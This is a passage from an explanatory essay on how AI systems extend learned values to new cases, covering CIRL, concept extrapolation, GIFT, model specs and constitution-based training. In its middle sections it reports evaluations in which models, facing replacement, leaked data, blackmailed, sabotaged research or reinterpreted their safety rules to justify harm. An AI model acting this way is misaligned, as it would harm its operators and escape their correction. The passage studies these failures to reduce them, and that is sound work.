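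The optimists' best evidence is that models often behave acceptably in cases their training didn't cover. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models' behaviour on a range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model improved in subject areas absent from its training and became harder to push into bad behaviour with a hostile persona. Their results with other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough or newer models had less room to improve.

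These results are evidence that training can produce good behaviour that extends beyond the training cases. They don't show what goal the model learned, because a model that had learned what graders like could also do well on the tests. They also provide little evidence about whether a model's judgements would remain accurate under a stronger search. A reward model that judges 99 plans in 100 correctly may be good enough to check one plan for the shopkeeper, but still lead her to a worthless one if a system uses it to choose from 1,000.

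## What can a system do when its data do not settle a new case?

Searching less intensively for high scores limits the harm a wrong score can do, but it doesn't correct the score. When several preferences fit the data but imply different answers in a new case, the system needs something besides the data to choose among them. It can ask the person. It can also keep track of the possible preferences separately, find where they differ, and extend the right one to new cases. Or its developers can write down principles and train it to apply them. Each approach brings back some of the explicit specification that developers hoped to avoid by having the system learn from evidence.

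### Asking the person

Suppose a household robot is clearing a spare room and finds a box of old letters. It estimates a 70% chance that the owner wants the box thrown out, in which case throwing it out is worth 10 to her, and a 30% chance that she treasures the letters, in which case throwing them out is worth −40. On average, throwing out the box is worth (0.7 × 10) − (0.3 × 40) = −5, so leaving it alone, which is worth 0, is better. But the robot could also ask her and throw out the box only if she says yes. If the time and annoyance of being asked count as −1, asking is worth (0.7 × 10) − 1 = 6 on average, so the robot should ask.

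The robot shouldn't always ask. If *p* is the chance that she wants the box gone, throwing it out without asking is worth 50*p* − 40 and asking is worth 10*p* − 1. Asking is best when *p* is between 0.1 and 0.975. Above that range the robot should throw out the box, and below it the robot should leave the box alone.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game between a human and a robot. The human knows her reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability for each function she might have. Both receive the human's reward, so the robot gains by finding out what she wants and she gains by teaching it. A robot that watched her make coffee every morning would therefore want her to have coffee, whereas in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning it would want coffee for itself if it adopted the reward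 function it inferred.

A person may behave differently when teaching than when acting alone. In an example from the paper, the human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Acting alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, her own items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. A robot that assumes people always do what is best for them at that moment would misinterpret her choice.

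Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in simulation, with a robot that had to learn which parts of a map were valuable. Across 500 randomly chosen reward functions, the robot lost less reward when the simulated human took a route that showed it several valuable places than when the human went straight to the best one. The computation required grows quickly with the number of possible reward functions, but *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a much faster method that doesn't require the human to be perfectly rational.

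Uncertainty protects the owner less once the robot can no longer learn from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot working alone should maximise the average of the reward functions it still considers possible. With the numbers above, it would leave the letters alone. But if losing treasured letters scored −20 instead of −40, the average would be +1, and the robot would throw out the box despite a 30% chance that she treasures the letters.

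### When asking doesn't help

The right answer has to be among the possibilities the robot considers. If the owner wants her sister to have the letters but the robot considers only "throw out" and "keep", her reply "Yes, I'd like them gone" will make it wrongly confident that she wants them thrown out. Further evidence can't correct this, because the standard rule for updating probabilities multiplies each possibility's starting probability by how well that possibility fits the evidence. A possibility that was left out has a starting probability of zero, so it stays at zero.

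The robot also has to recognise when it is unsure. Suppose it has never come across old letters, treats them as waste paper and estimates a 99% chance that she wants them gone, when the real chance is 70%. It then calculates an expected value of 9.5 for throwing them out and 8.9 for asking, so it throws them out without asking. At the real chance of 70%, the expected value of throwing them out is −5. Reward models are prone to this error because they output a score whether or not a text is familiar.

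The game also assumes that the owner has an answer. But someone whose view of the semi-sentient teddy bears depends on which comparison the interviewer makes has no fixed reward function for the robot to discover.

Of the three approaches, asking also requires people to specify the most, because a person has to decide the case itself. That is fine for one box of letters, but not for a system that makes thousands of decisions an hour, unless one answer can settle many cases.

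### Keeping several readings apart

Concept extrapolation, Armstrong's remedy for model splintering, is meant to extend a concept to situations where its usual features no longer occur together, so that one answer can cover more cases. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of an AI system that learns from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". The labels fit the faces and the words equally well. Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and their colleagues at the company Aligned AI try to have the system learn both readings, rather than one or a mixture, so that somebody can choose between them.

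But almost any data have far more than two readings. Another of Armstrong's examples uses pictures of one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a network could classify the pictures equally well by the upper left curve of one zero. Armstrong proposes using new pictures without labels. If many of them show a zero above a one, the readings worth keeping are "top digit" and "bottom digit", because those features no longer match.

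*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which two classifiers learn from the same labelled examples and then classify new, unlabelled ones. If the first classifier gives a 70% chance that a photograph shows a water bird and the second gives 40%, the chance that the first answers yes and the second answers no is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. If both give 90%, that chance is 9%. The method selects the photographs with the highest chance of disagreement and trains the classifiers to disagree about them more confidently. A small accidental difference between the classifiers can then grow into two distinct concepts.

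They tested this on photographs in which water birds usually appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The labels gave only the type of bird. For comparison, they used ordinary training and DivDis, a similar method that Lee and colleagues, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had developed. The table shows how often each method was correct:

| Method | Type of bird | Type of background | Type of bird, in the hardest group of photographs |
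|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 85% | 63% | 51% |
| DivDis | 91% | 73% | 68% |
| ACE | 93% | 91% | 71% |

ACE learned to recognise the background almost as well as the bird, although nobody had labelled the backgrounds. But a developer has to tell ACE how often to expect the two readings to disagree in the new data. These results assume at least 50%. When the developer assumed at least 10%, accuracy on the hardest group fell to 54%, close to that of ordinary training. Daniels and colleagues add that the classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant, as long as both still fit the labels. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, which examines methods of this kind, found that using the second-best design choice instead of the best could lower accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, and that learning more readings didn't solve the problem.

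### One answer for 50,000 levels

The same approach can distinguish between goals. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) used a video game in which an agent earns a reward for collecting a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned the same reward. When the team then put the coin in random places, the standard agent often ran past it and kept jumping against the wall at the far end.

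Their own agent explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate reward functions, which matched the two goals. One version maximised the average of the two, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prescribe for a robot that can't ask. For the other version, a person looked at a picture of what each candidate counted as success and picked the right one. The agent then practised on the new levels, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The team tested all the agents on 50,000 levels:

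| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right without any learning | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximises the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| Pursues the candidate that a person chose | 71.7% |

This is a good result for a single answer, though the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. It also had to see the new levels before it could tell which goals no longer coincided. Nobody can collect unlabelled examples of a technology that doesn't exist yet, although a system might be able to generate hypothetical ones.

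The person in this experiment knew what she wanted, because the game's designers had built it around the coin. Values may be less clear. Armstrong says that some concepts have more than one legitimate successor. "Temperature" once meant how hot something feels, and it now has a second meaning in physics. He doesn't think any theory guarantees that concept extrapolation will succeed or fail for human values. His favourite example of success is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But that took more than a century of argument, and showing two pictures to the people who wrote the phrase would probably not have made it faster.

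### Inferring the reason behind an example

A language model may be able to choose the right interpretation of the data by itself, since it has learned from text why people do things. Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) tested this with robot arms in *GIFT*. Suppose someone shows a robot how to pack a paintbrush for an art class, and next time the table holds modelling clay, a dish scrubber and a toothbrush. The clay suits an art class, but a system that compares objects by appearance would pack the scrubber, and one that compares them by name would pack the toothbrush.

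GIFT gives a language model some demonstrations that a person preferred and some that they didn't, and the language model writes down the intention that would explain the difference, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters a new object, such as clay, the language model classifies it by whether it serves that intention. If it does, the robot treats the clay as if it were a familiar art supply, such as a paintbrush, and applies the reward function it has already learned. Otherwise, the robot treats the object as irrelevant.

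Amin and colleagues tested how often GIFT and other methods correctly predicted which of two sequences of movements a person would prefer. The four tasks involved more than 50 objects that were absent from training. GIFT beat the next best method by 20% on two tasks, packing a bag and putting things in a drawer, and by 7% on two simpler ones. It also beat the same language model without the inferred intention, so inferring the reason for the demonstration helped beyond general knowledge about objects. De Font-Reaulx's account of how people extend their values would predict this.

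A demonstration can fit more than one intention. Packing a paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but only the first includes clay. Amin and colleagues report that the language model may infer an intention that is too broad or too narrow, and that GIFT can't yet abstain when it is uncertain. They also chose the intention behind each task themselves, so every task had a correct answer.

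GIFT suggests an intention that makes sense to people but keeps no alternative to it, while ACE keeps two readings but cannot check whether either would make sense to anyone. A language model could instead list several plausible intentions, and the robot could ask the person only when those intentions conflict over an object on the table. Amin and colleagues propose something close to this as future work.

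With GIFT, the person only has to provide demonstrations. But when the demonstrations fit more than one intention, the language model picks the one people usually have, which may not be what this person meant.

### Putting the reason into words

Developers can avoid this guess by stating the reasons themselves. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the character and priorities the company wants its models to have. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as a move away from a simple list of rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar document that combines background values with explicit rules. The company revises it as it learns from real use.

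Developers can use such documents in training in several ways. A model can draft an answer, compare it with the relevant principle and rewrite it, and developers can then train on the rewritten answer. They can also generate many articles and stories that discuss the principles, and train a model on these before it sees any examples of good behaviour.

Documents that explain an assistant's preferences can change how a model extends them to new cases. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained an assistant's preferences among cheeses by a liking for affordable things. They trained another copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed these preferences, such as cream cheese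 over Brie. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second became more favourable to America on economic and cultural questions.

The team then tested a more serious case. The models acted as a company's email agent, came across information that they might be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking data. Their training conversations were much simpler and included no tools. Training on documents and then on conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but no documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. With far more conversations of that kind, the second model did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of conversations needed.

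Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared examples with and without reasons more directly. Their tests tempted Claude Sonnet 4 to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it gave in 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation, the rate fell to about 3%.

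Some examples that were less similar to the tests worked even better. Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on conversations in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice based on the constitution. Training on these conversations matched the best result from examples that resembled the tests, with about 1/28 as much text, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the team left out the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%. The rewriting may have improved the answers in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons.

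These are the best results so far for getting models to apply values in unfamiliar cases, but the tests put models in new situations where they might misbehave and the right answer was clear. For example, hardly anyone needs to think about whether an email agent should blackmail its employer. The experiments show that explanations help a model apply a value in such situations. They provide little evidence about cases where people would have to work out what the value implies.

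A developer can also supply principles when the model is already in use. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and Haque (2026) had models draft an answer, assess it against a list of principles and revise it, without further training. The answers followed the principles better, even when these were quite different from those emphasised in training, and serious violations became rarer. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains a model to do this with a different random selection of principles each time, so that it learns to reason about principles in general. The evaluation used principles and subject areas absent from training. With a system like this, the widow deciding whether to move in with her daughter could state her own principles instead of relying on the developer's.

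### Do words settle what examples leave open?

The choices in the cheese experiment were consistent with two values, and a written explanation determined which one the model learned. The choices alone did not settle the new cases, since the same choices led to different preferences when the explanation changed. Developers who write principles therefore still have to specify reasons, though they leave the model to work out the verdicts. If their explanation of people's choices is wrong, the model will consistently apply the wrong value to new cases.

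Written principles are also open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues describe a system instructed to be helpful to users, and a student who asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing would help them learn, and explaining the ideas without the answers might do some of both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which of these is right. Adding principles doesn't reliably fix this, because a developer can't infer how a system will behave with three principles from how it behaves with two. Edelman and colleagues think that asking the user what they mean "only defers the problem", since the system would still need to tell whether the reply expressed a value or a passing wish.

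Li and colleagues measured a related problem. Some of their models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harmful actions. The team compared three documents containing the same five rules, two of which had additions of equal length:

| Document | Rate of misusing the rules, first model | Rate of misusing the rules, second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with detailed subrules | 12% | 2% |
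| Rules with the reasons for them | 2% | 0% |

Both additions helped, and the reasons helped more. So the ambiguity of words can be a smaller problem in practice than Edelman and colleagues' argument suggests, at least when the text is long enough to include explanations. A document with 20 pages on the purpose of helpfulness would probably deal with the exam case, but writing one that deals with cases its authors can't imagine would be harder.

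Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would give values a definite structure without fixing their content, much as grammar constrains how people form sentences but not what they say. Such a model would record why a value matters, how it relates to other values, and what would count as an improvement on it. If honesty conflicts with tact, for example, a broader value such as respect for the other person may explain when each should take priority.

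Klingefjord and colleagues have built one such process. They interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. They asked what people would pay attention to when choosing a response, such as whether it was kind or supportive. The process leaves out anything people want only as a means to something else. A preference survey would instead record which advice people wanted ChatGPT to give, and a request for written principles might produce slogans such as "pro-life".

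This should make values easier to extend than slogans, because the girl's parents and her doctor might disagree about abortion but agree about how to speak to her. The approach's designers still have to make a normative assumption about what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Nobody has shown that it gives better answers in new situations than well-explained text does. For the semi-sentient teddy bears, a thick model might record that people care about suffering because of what it is like for the one who suffers. Somebody would still have to decide how much that reason applies to a bear made partly from human brain tissue.
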